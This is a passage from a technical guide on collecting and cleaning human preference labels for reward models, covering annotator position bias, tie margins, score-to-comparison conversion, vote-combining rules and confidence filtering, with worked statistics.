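Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of position bias. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four AI models at once, in four randomly positioned panels, and ranked the models after each round of conversations. Without position bias, each position would hold the favourite 25% of the time. The first three positions held it 24.1%, 23.2% and 24.1% of the time, and the last held it 28.6%. The odds ratio for the last position was 1.19, a shift of about 0.17 in log-odds. If the same shift applied to a choice between two near-equal outputs, preferences would split about 54 to 46.

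Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, holding its own conversations and ranking the models. These simulated users ranked the first-listed model highest in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed in only 7.2%. Their bias was much larger than the real participants' and ran in the opposite direction, so a pilot with simulated annotators is a poor guide to how people will respond to a layout.

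The direction of position bias can change among people too. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) asked paid online workers to pick the best of two or eight answers to questions about English, with the answers in random order. Workers favoured answers near the top when there were eight, but favoured the last answer when there were two. The researchers could not explain the two-answer result, for which they report a p-value below one in a million. If the 913 two-answer choices were independent, that p-value implies a split of at least 58 to 42, wider than the one in HelpSteer2-Preference. When the page also showed made-up vote counts and sorted the answers by them, workers favoured the top answer even when there were only two.

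Burghardt and colleagues also studied a change in how Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, ordered answers with equal scores. Until August 2009, the sites listed these answers from oldest to newest, so the higher answer was also the older one. They then switched to random order, which separated position from age. Using about 200,000 votes from before the switch and 2.8 million from after it on the network's largest site, the researchers estimate that a slightly higher position can raise an answer's chance of being chosen by up to 30%. The effect is probably smaller for annotators, because they are instructed to read both outputs, while a website visitor can vote for the first good answer and leave.

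In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured position bias by showing pairs of AI answers in both orders and counting how often a judge picked the same position both times. Crowd workers, who compared 750 pairs, did so 20% of the time for the position they favoured more, compared with 32% for the AI model Vicuna. The researchers conclude that people are biased, though less so than most AI judges.

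The human figure doesn't show that. A judge who tosses a coin each time picks the first position in both orders 25% of the time, and the researchers' random baseline was 0.24 to 0.25. A careful judge with no position bias will also do this sometimes by chance, with probability 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.20, on a pair with a reward gap of 1. Measuring position bias requires the difference between how often judges pick the first position twice and how often they pick the second position twice, which a single worst-case figure leaves out.

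### Auditing for position bias

The basic audit counts how often the right-hand output wins among judgements that aren't ties. With random order, the expected share is 50% whatever the quality of the systems. The number of judgements needed depends on the smallest bias worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true right-hand share p, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no bias, an organiser needs:

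n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a split of 52 to 48, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0004, which gives about 4,900 judgements.

| Split between sides | Shift b if every pair is near-equal | Non-tied judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 52/48 | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| 53/47 | 0.12 | 2,200 |
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 780 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 190 |

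Ties increase the number of judgements needed. In the VideoReward test, annotators called about 42% of pairs a tie on overall quality. At that rate, getting 4,900 usable judgements means collecting about 8,450.

An organiser can detect position bias with fewer judgements by auditing near-equal pairs separately. Suppose every pair in a data set has a clear winner, with a gap of 2 in one direction or the other, and annotators have a bias of b = 0.19. The sides then split 52 to 48, which looks harmless. On near-equal pairs the same bias produces a split of almost 55 to 45, which about 900 judgements are enough to detect. The organiser should pick these pairs before seeing the comparisons, for instance by taking outputs that received equal scores when rated separately.

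The formula assumes independent judgements, but 100 answers from one person with a habit of clicking right are not independent. If annotators' true right-hand shares vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each annotator gives 100 answers, the audit needs about twice as many judgements. Left and right leanings in different groups can also average out to a pooled share of 50%. Each annotator's share is therefore worth checking, though 200 answers from one person will reveal only a lean of about 60 to 40 or more.

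The share of votes for the second response measures position bias only if the recorded order is the one annotators saw. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, with response positions randomised, people preferred the second response almost exactly half of the time. This would be good evidence that the annotators were unbiased if those were the positions on their screens. Shuffling the stored pairs after voting, however, would bring the share close to 50% no matter how biased the annotators were.

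Pairs shown in both orders allow a more direct estimate. Count the pairs in which the first output won both times, and those in which the second output won both times. If the two judgements of each pair are independent, the model above gives:

b = ½ × ln(first position won both times / second position won both times)

The reward gap cancels out of this ratio, so the formula works for any mixture of easy and near-equal pairs. If the first position won in both orders for 250 pairs and the second position won in both orders for 200, then b is ½ × ln(1.25), or 0.11, in favour of the first position. Different annotators should judge the two orders, because someone who recognises a pair may repeat their earlier answer.

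A changed answer is weak evidence of position bias by itself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose consistency across orders as one of several tests of whether annotators have a real preference to report. They also show that answers can vary widely without any change of order, citing an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such random changes raise both counts in the formula equally, so only an imbalance between them indicates a preference for one position.

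### What to do if a bias appears

Technical causes are the easiest to check. The software may have failed to randomise the order or to map some answers back to the right responses, one panel may load more slowly, or a long response on the right may run off the screen. If the bias comes from a few annotators, the organiser can retrain them and include their side preference in any reliability score the project uses for filtering.

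If the order was random, the existing labels are still usable. The analyst can add the order term to the training loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + s × b))))

Here s is +1 if the chosen output was on the favoured side and −1 if it was on the other. Training estimates b together with the reward model, and the developer then keeps only the scores. *Studying Detection Rule Generation* likewise bases its rankings on win rates that exclude the estimated order effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, fits an order term and a tie parameter in one model.

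Changing the position term b should have little effect on the estimated scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits a position term and finds that letting it differ between features has almost no effect on the scores. If every output appears equally often on both sides, a change in b raises an output's expected wins when it is on one side and lowers them by nearly the same amount when it is on the other.

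Data with a fixed order are harder to repair. If system X was always on the right, the labels alone can't separate its quality advantage from the position bias b, so the organiser needs some new judgements in random order. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which had workers rate AI outputs on job tasks, used a randomised wave of ratings to estimate the position effect and adjust the earlier ratings. The adjustment also includes the average difference between the two waves, so anything else that changed between them would affect it too. With a limited budget, I would collect new judgements on the near-equal pairs, in reverse order, because the bias is most likely to have changed the winner of those pairs.

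Deleting wins from the favoured side until the totals match is a poor substitute for randomising the order. Many of those wins are correct, and it is impossible to tell from a single label whether it is one of them.

### Models that read both outputs together

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each output separately and does not receive its position. Adding a copy of each training pair with the two outputs swapped therefore only duplicates the pair, because the chosen and rejected outputs stay the same and so does the loss.

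Other evaluators read the prompt and both responses together and then name the better one, so the order of the responses is part of their input. Such a model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference could be right on about 53% of the pairs with a winner by always answering "Response 2". Developers can remove this shortcut by training on each pair in both orders, with the label changed to match, so that always choosing one position is right exactly half of the time.

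Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding a copy of each training pair with the two responses swapped. Their model, which writes a comparison of the responses before naming a winner, scored 88.1% on RewardBench with the swapped copies and 86.8% without them. The gain was largest in the category that compares good responses with great ones, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.2%. On ordinary chat and on reasoning, the model did slightly better without the copies. Swapping also doubles the number of training examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

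A model trained on pairs in random order can still favour one position. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained this way that reached 94.9% accuracy when the preferred reply always came first, but 19.2% when the researchers swapped the replies. It chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. Its mean accuracy across the two orders was 57%, not far above guessing. Such models therefore need testing in both orders after training. General-purpose AI judges need the same test, because in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) they chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%.

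Swapped copies also cannot correct the annotators' own position bias. If someone chose B only because it was on the right, both the original example and its swapped copy label B as the better response. The model no longer learns to prefer a side, but it still learns that B is better.

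## Turning scores into wins, losses and ties

Once the organiser has matched every score to the right output, a short rule turns the scores into labels. Average each output's scores, subtract, and compare the result with a tie margin m:

gap = mean score of A − mean score of B

A wins if the gap is above m, B wins if it is below −m, and anything else is a tie, including a gap of exactly m or −m. In the running example, A averages 3.67 and B averages 3.33, so the gap is 0.33.

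| Tie margin | Label for the running example | Lead in total points needed for a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins | 1 |
| 0.5 | Tie | 2 |
| 1 | Tie | 4 |

The last column assumes three raters per output, whose totals here are 11 and 10. With three raters, the gap between averages is always a multiple of a third of a point, so margins of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all give the same labels. Comparing totals is safer than comparing averages in software, because computers store most fractions inexactly and a gap that should equal the margin can come out slightly above or below it.

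### Cancelling personal leniency

The organiser can also subtract each annotator's two scores first and then average the differences. In the running example the differences are +1, 0 and 0, which again average 0.33. The two methods always give the same result when the same people rate both outputs, and both cancel leniency, because someone who adds half a point to everything adds it to both A and B. But the separate differences also show that only one of the three annotators scored the two outputs differently.

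The methods give different results when some people rated only one of the outputs. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although some of that range may reflect the paintings, since experts in different categories rated different ones. Suppose two people rate both outputs, the strictest of these experts gives A its third score, and the most lenient gives B its third. If the outputs are equally good, B's mean score will be higher by 1.35 / 3, or 0.45 points, on average. Using only the within-annotator differences removes this error but discards the two unmatched scores.

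If the outputs have no raters in common, the organiser can standardise the scores instead. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) describes how WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, does this. The organisers subtract each rater's mean from that rater's scores, divide by the rater's standard deviation, and then average across raters.

Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for how widely people spread their scores, which subtraction does not. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, so some people's score differences would count far more than others' in a plain average. But standardising assumes everyone saw a similar mix of outputs, so someone who happened to rate mostly poor ones would have all their scores raised.

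### Setting the margin from rating error

Two equal outputs rarely get equal averages. Let s be the rating error, meaning the standard deviation of one person's score around the average that the output would get from a very large group of raters. With n raters per output and independent errors:

standard deviation of the gap between equal outputs = s × √(2 / n)

If one rater's scores have a standard deviation of s = 0.8 and three raters score each response, the difference between two mean scores has a standard deviation of 0.65. A margin of 1 is 1.53 times that. About 13% of a normal distribution lies further from the centre, so about one in eight equal pairs is still labelled a win.

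To limit false wins to 5% of equal pairs, the organiser can set the margin at 1.96 times the standard deviation of the gap.

| Raters per output | Standard deviation of the gap | Equal pairs that become wins at a margin of 1 | Margin that limits false wins to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 38% | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 13% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 5% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.5% | 0.70 |

The normal approximation treats the gap as continuous, so under it, counting a gap exactly equal to the margin as a tie or a win makes no difference. With real ratings it can. Suppose raters give an average output a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 32%, 36% and 32%, which makes s equal to 0.8. For two such outputs with three raters each, the exact chance of a gap above 1 is 7%, while the chance of a gap of 1 or more is 20%. Counting a gap of exactly 1 as a win rather than a tie therefore almost triples the number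 of false wins, so a published margin should come with the rule for gaps equal to it.

To estimate s, the organiser can have several people rate the same outputs, calculate the variance of each output's scores, average those variances and take the square root. If the same people rate both outputs in a pair, it is better to use the difference between each person's two scores. The standard deviation of the gap is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, which excludes leniency. For example, if leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the remaining error has one of 0.62, the total is the same 0.8 as before. But when the same three people rate both outputs, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.51 instead of 0.65, and only 5% of equal pairs become wins at a margin of 1.

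In the running example, the differences of +1, 0 and 0 give a standard deviation of the mean of 0.33, the same size as the gap, but an estimate from three numbers is very rough. Pooling the differences across the whole data set gives a steadier estimate. The resulting margin applies to human scores, and developers who use a margin on a trained model's scores at test time have to choose that margin separately.

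### What a wider margin costs

A wider margin also turns real preferences into ties. The next table uses the normal approximation with s = 0.8 and three raters. The true gap is the gap a very large group of raters would give.

| Tie margin | Equal pairs that become wins | True gap of 0.5: right winner / wrong winner | True gap of 1: right winner / wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% / 22% | 94% / 6% |
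| 0.5 | 44% | 50% / 6% | 78% / 1% |
| 1 | 13% | 22% / 1% | 50% / 0.1% |

At a margin of 1, half of the pairs with a true gap of one point become ties, as do more than three quarters of those with a true gap of half a point. Almost no wins go to the worse output, but false wins between equal outputs are still fairly common among the remaining wins. Suppose half of the pairs in a data set are equal and the other half have a true gap of 0.5. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 reduces the share of pairs labelled as wins from 100% to 18%, but the share of those wins that come from equal pairs only falls from 50% to 35%.

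More raters help with both problems. With ten raters and a margin of 0.5, 33% of pairs count as wins, and 24% of those wins come from equal pairs. Extra ratings are most useful for near-equal outputs, so an organiser with a limited budget could start with three raters and add more only when the gap is close to the margin. The organiser should fix the threshold for adding ratings in advance, because collecting more until one output wins would produce extra false wins.

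The translation competition WMT has for years required a wide margin between scores before judging one translation better than another. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that WMT turns scores into better-or-worse judgements when translations have fewer than 15 ratings each. Two translations must differ by at least 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and WMT discards the other pairs. The scale's guidelines define levels at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, so 25 points is one full level.

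Discarding close pairs may have affected a model that the translation company Unbabel trained on these judgements. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), this model judged individual translations well, but judged whole translation systems less well than the company's score-predicting models did. The researchers believe it had learned to separate clear cases and struggled with the rest. They did not test this by changing the margin, and the models also had different training objectives, so this explanation is only plausible.

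Training on pairs wrongly labeled as ties can also do harm. Lian and colleagues warn that it weakens a reward model's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Coarse scales limit the choice of margin. If one person gives each output a whole-number score, the possible gaps are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so every margin from 0 up to just below 1 gives the same labels. Even a margin of 0 can produce many ties. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which compares ratings with rankings as feedback for language models, 57.4% of pairs became "equal" when the researchers converted ratings into rankings. A developer who trained only on pairs with a winner would lose more than half of the data.

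### What equal scores hide

Some of those ties are real preferences that the scale was too coarse to record. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% of equal-score pairs had a consistent preference. Even if half of those preferences were guesses, a rule that treats equal scores as ties would mislabel more than a fifth of the equal-score pairs.

In the same data, Wang and colleagues report that 58.0% of slight preferences had a helpfulness gap of one point, while 93.4% of strong preferences had a gap of three or four. Widening the margin to 1 would therefore turn at least 58% of the slight preferences into ties and keep nearly all of the strong ones. That suits a developer who wants only clear examples, but it removes much of the data relevant to training a reward model that can choose between two good answers.

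Lost preferences like these may also be why converted scores worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' early Bradley-Terry training.

Zhao and colleagues' data on paintings allow a more direct comparison, because each expert both scored the paintings and compared 612 pairs per category. The researchers converted each expert's scores into wins, losses and ties for those same pairs.

| Measure of agreement among five experts | Direct comparisons | Converted scores |
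|---|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five gave the same label | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four gave the same label | 65.6% | 52.7% |

Since the people, pairs and possible labels were the same, the lower agreement must come from how the experts gave their judgements. The scale may not be the only cause, because the experts scored all the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, when they knew the paintings better.

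*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more favourable view of converting scores into comparisons. Its judges mark whether a response meets each criterion on a list, and the response with the higher total wins. The paper argues that developers can always recover comparisons from such scores but cannot recover the scores from comparisons, because a vote for A does not show which criteria A met. The second claim is right, but the first holds only if "better" means a higher total on that list. If people would prefer one of two responses with equal totals, perhaps for a reason that no criterion covers, the scores do not record that preference.

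Where a data set has both scores and comparisons, the organiser can check how often they conflict. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, defines a noise rate for this purpose:

noise rate = share of pairs in which the direct label is a win for one output but the other has the higher score

Equal scores never count as a conflict under this definition, so the rate counts only reversals, which are worse than the missed preferences it leaves out. The paper points out that cleaning only the scores or only the comparisons cannot make the two consistent, and it adjusts the scores until none of them contradicts a comparison. If an annotator scored A 3 and B 4 but chose A, ordinary isotonic regression, a standard method for this kind of adjustment, would change both scores to 3.5. This is sensible if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores, but if the comparisons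 have position bias, the adjustment copies that bias into the scores.

### Tiered rankings

Annotators can also sort several outputs into tiers, which gives wins and ties without any numerical margin. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of experts rank five edited images at a time and write the result in a form such as 1|234|5, where image 1 is best, images 2, 3 and 4 tie for second, and image 5 is worst.

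A ranking gives a label for every pair of images. The image in the higher tier wins, and images in the same tier tie. Five images make ten pairs, so the ranking 1|234|5 gives seven wins and three ties, and 3|12|45 gives eight wins and two ties. Luo and colleagues left out the ties, which gave them 3,072 pairs with a winner across three quality dimensions.

In a tiered ranking, if images 2 and 3 tie and images 3 and 4 tie, then 2 and 4 must tie as well. A margin doesn't require this, because small differences can add up. With average scores of 3.8, 3.4 and 3.0 and a margin of 0.5, the neighbouring outputs tie but the first beats the last. Annotators who sort such a series into tiers must either put a boundary between two outputs they can't tell apart or leave a noticeable difference inside one tier. An organiser who wants to use the ties in training could therefore show annotators the best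 and worst candidates from each large tier side by side.

In *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five annotators rated each edited image as good, medium or poor, and a majority vote with discussion decided its tier. When two images landed in the same tier, the researchers ordered them by the annotators' ratings of two narrower qualities, faithfulness to the edit and visual realism. This produces more winners from a coarse scale, but the extra winners reflect the narrower ratings and not a judgement of overall quality. If one image is more faithful and the other more realistic, the winner depends on how the researchers combine the two ratings.

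### Counting votes when ties are allowed

When several people compare a pair and can choose a tie, the organiser needs a rule for combining their votes. In the running example, one person votes for A and two choose a tie. The pair is labelled a tie if the rule takes the most common answer, but a win for A if it ignores tie votes.

A more elaborate rule comes from LPG-Bench, a benchmark for images made from long prompts, which Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, built with 15 annotators. They apply these steps in order:

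1. If A, B or "tie" gets at least 10 of the 15 votes, that is the label.
2. Otherwise, set the ties aside. If at least 8 votes remain and one image has at least 75% of them, that image wins.
3. Otherwise, three senior experts vote. If all three give different answers, the pair is a tie.

A pair with seven votes for A, six for B and two ties goes to the experts, as does one with five of each. But with six votes for A, two for B and seven ties, A wins because it has exactly 75% of the eight votes that weren't ties, even though "tie" was the most common answer and only 40% of annotators chose A. This is reasonable if the label should show which option people prefer when they see a difference, but less suitable if it should show whether most people see one.

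Random guessing can also meet the thresholds fairly often. If all 15 annotators see no difference and pick a side at random, one image or the other gets 10 or more votes about 30% of the time. If seven choose a tie and eight guess, one image or the other gets at least six of the eight votes about 29% of the time. The rule therefore relies on annotators choosing a tie when they are unsure, and people differ widely in how readily they do so. Zhao and colleagues' experts chose ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who did so more often agreed less with the group.

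Each of these rules gives a 10–5 win and a 15–0 win the same label, so the full vote count is worth storing for later filtering or softer training targets.

### Ties that hide opposite advantages

Two outputs can have the same overall score because they are alike or because their different strengths cancel out. In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored edited images from 1 to 4 on how well they followed the instruction and on visual quality. Two images that both have scores of 3 and 3 tie on the total. An image with 4 and 2 also ties with one with 2 and 4, but annotators can easily tell those two apart.

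Such ties could be common. Two images with equal totals either match on both dimensions or each beat the other on one. If all 16 combinations of scores were equally likely and the images were unrelated, 64% of ties in the total would be of the second kind. The real share is probably lower, because good images tend to do well on both dimensions, but it is still unsafe to assume that equal totals mean equal quality.

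The organiser can solve this by computing the gap on each dimension before adding the scores. If each output leads the other by more than the margin on at least one dimension, the organiser can label the pair "mixed" instead of "tie". Wu and colleagues also handle these pairs separately, training on each one twice with opposite labels.

### Conversion errors and how to spot them

Conversion code can wrongly give every tie to the first output, A, if it chooses A whenever A's score is greater than *or equal to* B's, or if it uses a function that returns the first of several equal maximum values. In *Peering Through Preferences*, 57.4% of pairs are equal, so if the rest split evenly, this error would make the first output win about 79% of the time. Swapping A and B in every pair and running the conversion again would reveal the error, because every win should change sides and every tie should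 stay a tie. Randomising which output is stored first would hide the lopsided total, but the false wins would remain as noise.

The choice between > and ≥ also affects published accuracy figures. Luo and colleagues count a model as right only if it gives the preferred image a higher score, so equal scores count as mistakes. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters reached 32.5% on one of their dimensions. Random guessing would average 50%, so the model probably gave both images the same score in many pairs.

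Another common mistake is to treat all pairs from a prompt as independent evidence. Seven candidates give 21 pairs, and each candidate appears in six of them, so one careless score can affect six labels. Wu and colleagues' 9,557 prompts with seven scored images each would give 200,697 pairs, which matches the "over 200K" they report. These pairs come from about 67,000 scored images, and only one annotator scored each training image. Using every pair from a ranking is normal practice, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT did so. The usual precautions are to weight the pairs so that prompts with many candidates don't dominate training, and to calculate uncertainty by prompt.

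Wang, Duan and colleagues treated the 12,832 pairs in LPG-Bench as independent, although they came from only 200 prompts, or about 64 pairs per prompt. They concluded that any accuracy above 50.73% beats guessing at the 95% level. If a scoring method's successes have a correlation of just 0.05 within a prompt, the margin of error doubles and the threshold rises to about 51.5%. ImageReward, one of the methods they tested, scored 50.83%, which is above their threshold but below the corrected one.

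Pairs from the same prompt can also inflate test accuracy when they end up in both the training and the test data. If a developer splits the 21 pairs at random, with 90% for training, almost every test pair will involve outputs that also appear in the training data. A model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C can then correctly predict that A beats C without having learned anything about quality in general. A clear drop in accuracy when the developer splits the data again by prompt is a sign of this problem. The developer can prevent it by assigning whole prompts to training or test before making any pairs, and by keeping near-identical prompts together.

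Outside benchmarks also need to be checked for overlap with the training data. Wu and colleagues confirmed that their training data did not overlap with the three public benchmarks on which they tested their reward model. But they took 606 training prompts from a fourth benchmark, GEdit-Bench, and later used that benchmark to test an image editor trained on data the reward model had selected. The editor's training examples came from elsewhere, so any benefit from the overlap is indirect and probably small, but testing on new prompts would have ruled it out.

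The last error is using the same margin for scales with different spreads. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for visual quality and 1.5 for fidelity to the prompt. For randomly chosen pairs, a margin of 0.5 would produce about 52% ties on visual quality and 19% on fidelity. A large difference in tie rates is therefore a warning sign, but it can also be real, as in the VideoReward test, where annotators chose ties directly.

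Dividing every scale by its spread is only a partial fix, because a scale may have a narrow spread when the outputs really are similar, and shrinking the margin to match would turn rating error into wins. It is better to calculate each scale's margin from its own rating error and compare the resulting labels with a few hundred direct comparisons that include a tie option. If annotators can name a winner in many of the converted ties, the margin is too wide or the scale is too coarse. If they call many of the converted wins ties, the margin is too narrow.

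## Filtering pairs by confidence

After conversion, every pair has a label, but some labels would change if other annotators judged the pair. In the running example, with a margin of 0, A wins because one of the three annotators scored it a point higher. Confidence filtering removes pairs whose label is too likely to be wrong or arbitrary.

A tie margin measures how far apart two outputs are, while confidence measures how likely the same output is to win if the pair is rated again. A difference as small as a typo can give a confident label, but a two-point score gap deserves little confidence if each output was rated only once.

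| Source of confidence | How to compute it | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Share of annotators who chose the winner, or the spread of their graded labels | Several annotators per pair | Looks high when annotators share a habit |
| Stated certainty | Average of each annotator's own rating, such as "guess", "leaning" or "certain" | One more click | People use the words differently |
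| Repeat ratings | Share of pairs on which the same person picks the same output again | A second session | People may remember their first answer |
| Reward gaps from several models | Mean and standard deviation of the gap across models | Training several models | Models trained on the same data share errors |

### The filter behind HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference by agreement, in four steps:

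1. Find the three labels that lie closest together.
2. Drop the task if those three labels span more than two points on the −3 to +3 scale. This removed 10% of tasks.
3. Average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the task if the result is zero. This removed 22% of the tasks that were left.

The two cuts together removed about 30% of tasks. Here is how the rule treats some possible sets of labels:

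| Labels | Closest three | Span | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | 4 | – | Dropped |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2 | 0 | Dropped |
| +1, +2, +2 | +1, +2, +2 | 1 | +2 | Response 2 wins |
| −3, −3, +1, +2, +3 | +1, +2, +3 | 2 | +2 | Response 2 wins |

Together, the steps keep a task only if its three closest labels all favour the same response. After the spread test, the only split votes left among those three are mixes of −1 and +1, which always round to zero.

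As the last row of the table shows, the spread test can't remove a task with five labels, even when two people think Response 1 is much better. At least three of any five labels favour the same side, and labels on one side never span more than two points. Adding annotators therefore made the filter more lenient, although it gave the researchers more information about the disagreement. A rule that counts all the votes, such as requiring 80% to favour the winner, doesn't have this problem.

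### Why agreement rises after filtering

Most of the rise in HelpSteer2-Preference's weighted kappa came from the spread test. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outlying labels is an effective way to improve agreement. Some of the rise is automatic, though, because the filter keeps tasks with higher agreement and kappa then measures agreement on those tasks.

A calculation with random labels shows how large the automatic part can be. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six options at random for every task, and the organiser applies the same filter.

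| Stage | Kappa, HelpSteer2-Preference | Kappa, random labels | Random tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 | 0 | 100% |
| After the spread test | 0.843 | 0.83 | 28% |
| After dropping zeros | 0.878 | 0.86 | 25% |

Random labels end up with almost the same kappa as the real ones because the surviving labels always agree on the winner. They can differ only in strength, and those differences are small compared with the full width of the scale. The kappa calculation here measures distance in points on the −3 to +3 scale. If the software counts steps between the six options instead, the random figures are 0.76 and 0.77.

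The raw kappa of 0.489 is good evidence that the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference aren't random, since random labels would give about 0. But the filtered kappa adds very little to that evidence. A fairer way to measure the benefit of filtering is to hold back one annotator's label for each task, filter on the others, and check how often the held-back label agrees with the result. With random labels, it would agree half of the time however strict the filter was.

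### What unanimity keeps and removes

A stricter and more common rule keeps a pair only if all annotators chose the same output. Suppose three annotators work independently and each is right 70% of the time on pairs with a clear winner. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. They agree on 37% of these pairs, and 93% of those labels are right.

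Equal pairs can also pass the filter, and one in four will if every rater guesses. If 30% of the pairs in the data set are equal, they make up about 22% of the pairs that pass.

For 1,000 pairs, of which 300 are equal, the expected results are:

| Rule | Clear pairs, right label | Clear pairs, wrong label | Equal pairs with a winner | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 549 | 151 | 300 | 1,000 |
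| Unanimity | 240 | 19 | 75 | 334 |

Requiring unanimity removes 132 wrong labels and 225 arbitrary ones, but also 309 correct ones. It is much better at removing wrong labels than at removing equal pairs, whose share falls only from 30% to 22%.

Filtering works better with more annotators or more accurate ones. With five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, unanimous labels on clear pairs are right 99% of the time and equal pairs make up 14% of the pairs that pass, but only 14% of all pairs pass. With three annotators who are each right 90% of the time, equal pairs make up 13% of the pairs that pass, and 59% of all pairs pass. This difference matters when choosing between training annotators and hiring more of them.

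The 25% figure also assumes that people guess independently. If everyone follows the same tie-breaker, such as HelpSteer2-Preference's rule to prefer the shorter response, equal pairs always pass the unanimity filter. Position bias can also be shared. If all three annotators see the same layout and each picks the right-hand output in 55% of equal pairs, that output wins about 65% of the equal pairs that pass. Because requiring unanimity strengthens any bias annotators share, an organiser should look for such biases before filtering.

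Unanimity also exaggerates the strength of preferences. If a share p of annotators prefers A, then A's share of the unanimous labels is:

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The log-odds of this share are exactly three times the log-odds of p. If 70% of people would choose A, the Bradley-Terry reward gap should be ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. A model trained on unanimous labels for many such pairs would learn a gap of 2.54. It would still rank the two outputs correctly, but its probabilities would be overconfident, which matters if a developer later uses the size of the gap to decide which outputs are tied.

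Some projects require agreement on more than one question. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chat characters for a social product, covers a feature in which the model decides by itself to add a picture to a conversation. Because this decision is very subjective, the developers had several people review each example and kept only those with high agreement on both whether a picture suited that moment and whether its description captured the conversation. Each added question can remove many more examples. If reviewers agree on 60% of examples for each question, and agreement on one is unrelated to agreement on the other, only 36% of examples pass.

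### Asking annotators how sure they are

Asking a single annotator how certain they are of a choice gives a measure of confidence. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) did this in *PADMÉ* while building a test for AI judges of customer-service agents. Six annotators worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs of conversations. For each pair, they chose the better conversation on one criterion, such as friendliness, and marked the choice as a guess, leaning or certain.

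All three annotators were certain about 41 of the 150 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on those pairs and 0.270 on the other 109. Stated certainty was therefore associated with higher agreement, though 0.545 is still far from perfect.

When two annotators both said "certain", they chose the same conversation 78% of the time (137 of 176 cases), compared with 61% in all other cases (167 of 274). If each pair of conversations has one right answer and errors are independent, two annotators who agree 78% of the time are each right about 87% of the time, so roughly one "certain" answer in eight would be wrong.

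Annotators also differ in how readily they say they are certain. Two annotators were both certain on between 16 and 37 of their 75 shared pairs, depending on which two are compared. A filter that keeps only "certain" answers would favour confident annotators, who aren't necessarily the most accurate.

The organiser can correct for this by calibrating each annotator. This means calculating how often colleagues chose the same output at each of the annotator's levels of certainty, and using that percentage as the confidence score. One person's "leaning" may then count for more than another's "certain". Colleagues must also rate perhaps a few hundred of each annotator's pairs, since 75 pairs split over three levels leave too few at each level.

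### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings show whether an annotator has a stable preference. The organiser shows the annotator some pairs again after a delay, with the earlier answers hidden, and counts how often they pick the same output.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten of its participants repeated 75 judgements in all after three days. Each judgement compared two chatbot answers to one of the participant's own past questions, one that drew on personal information about the participant and one that did not.

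| First answer | Same side on the repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The form had an "about the same" option, so some of the changes may have been to that option rather than to the opposite preference. The 58.6% figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from coin tosses between two options.

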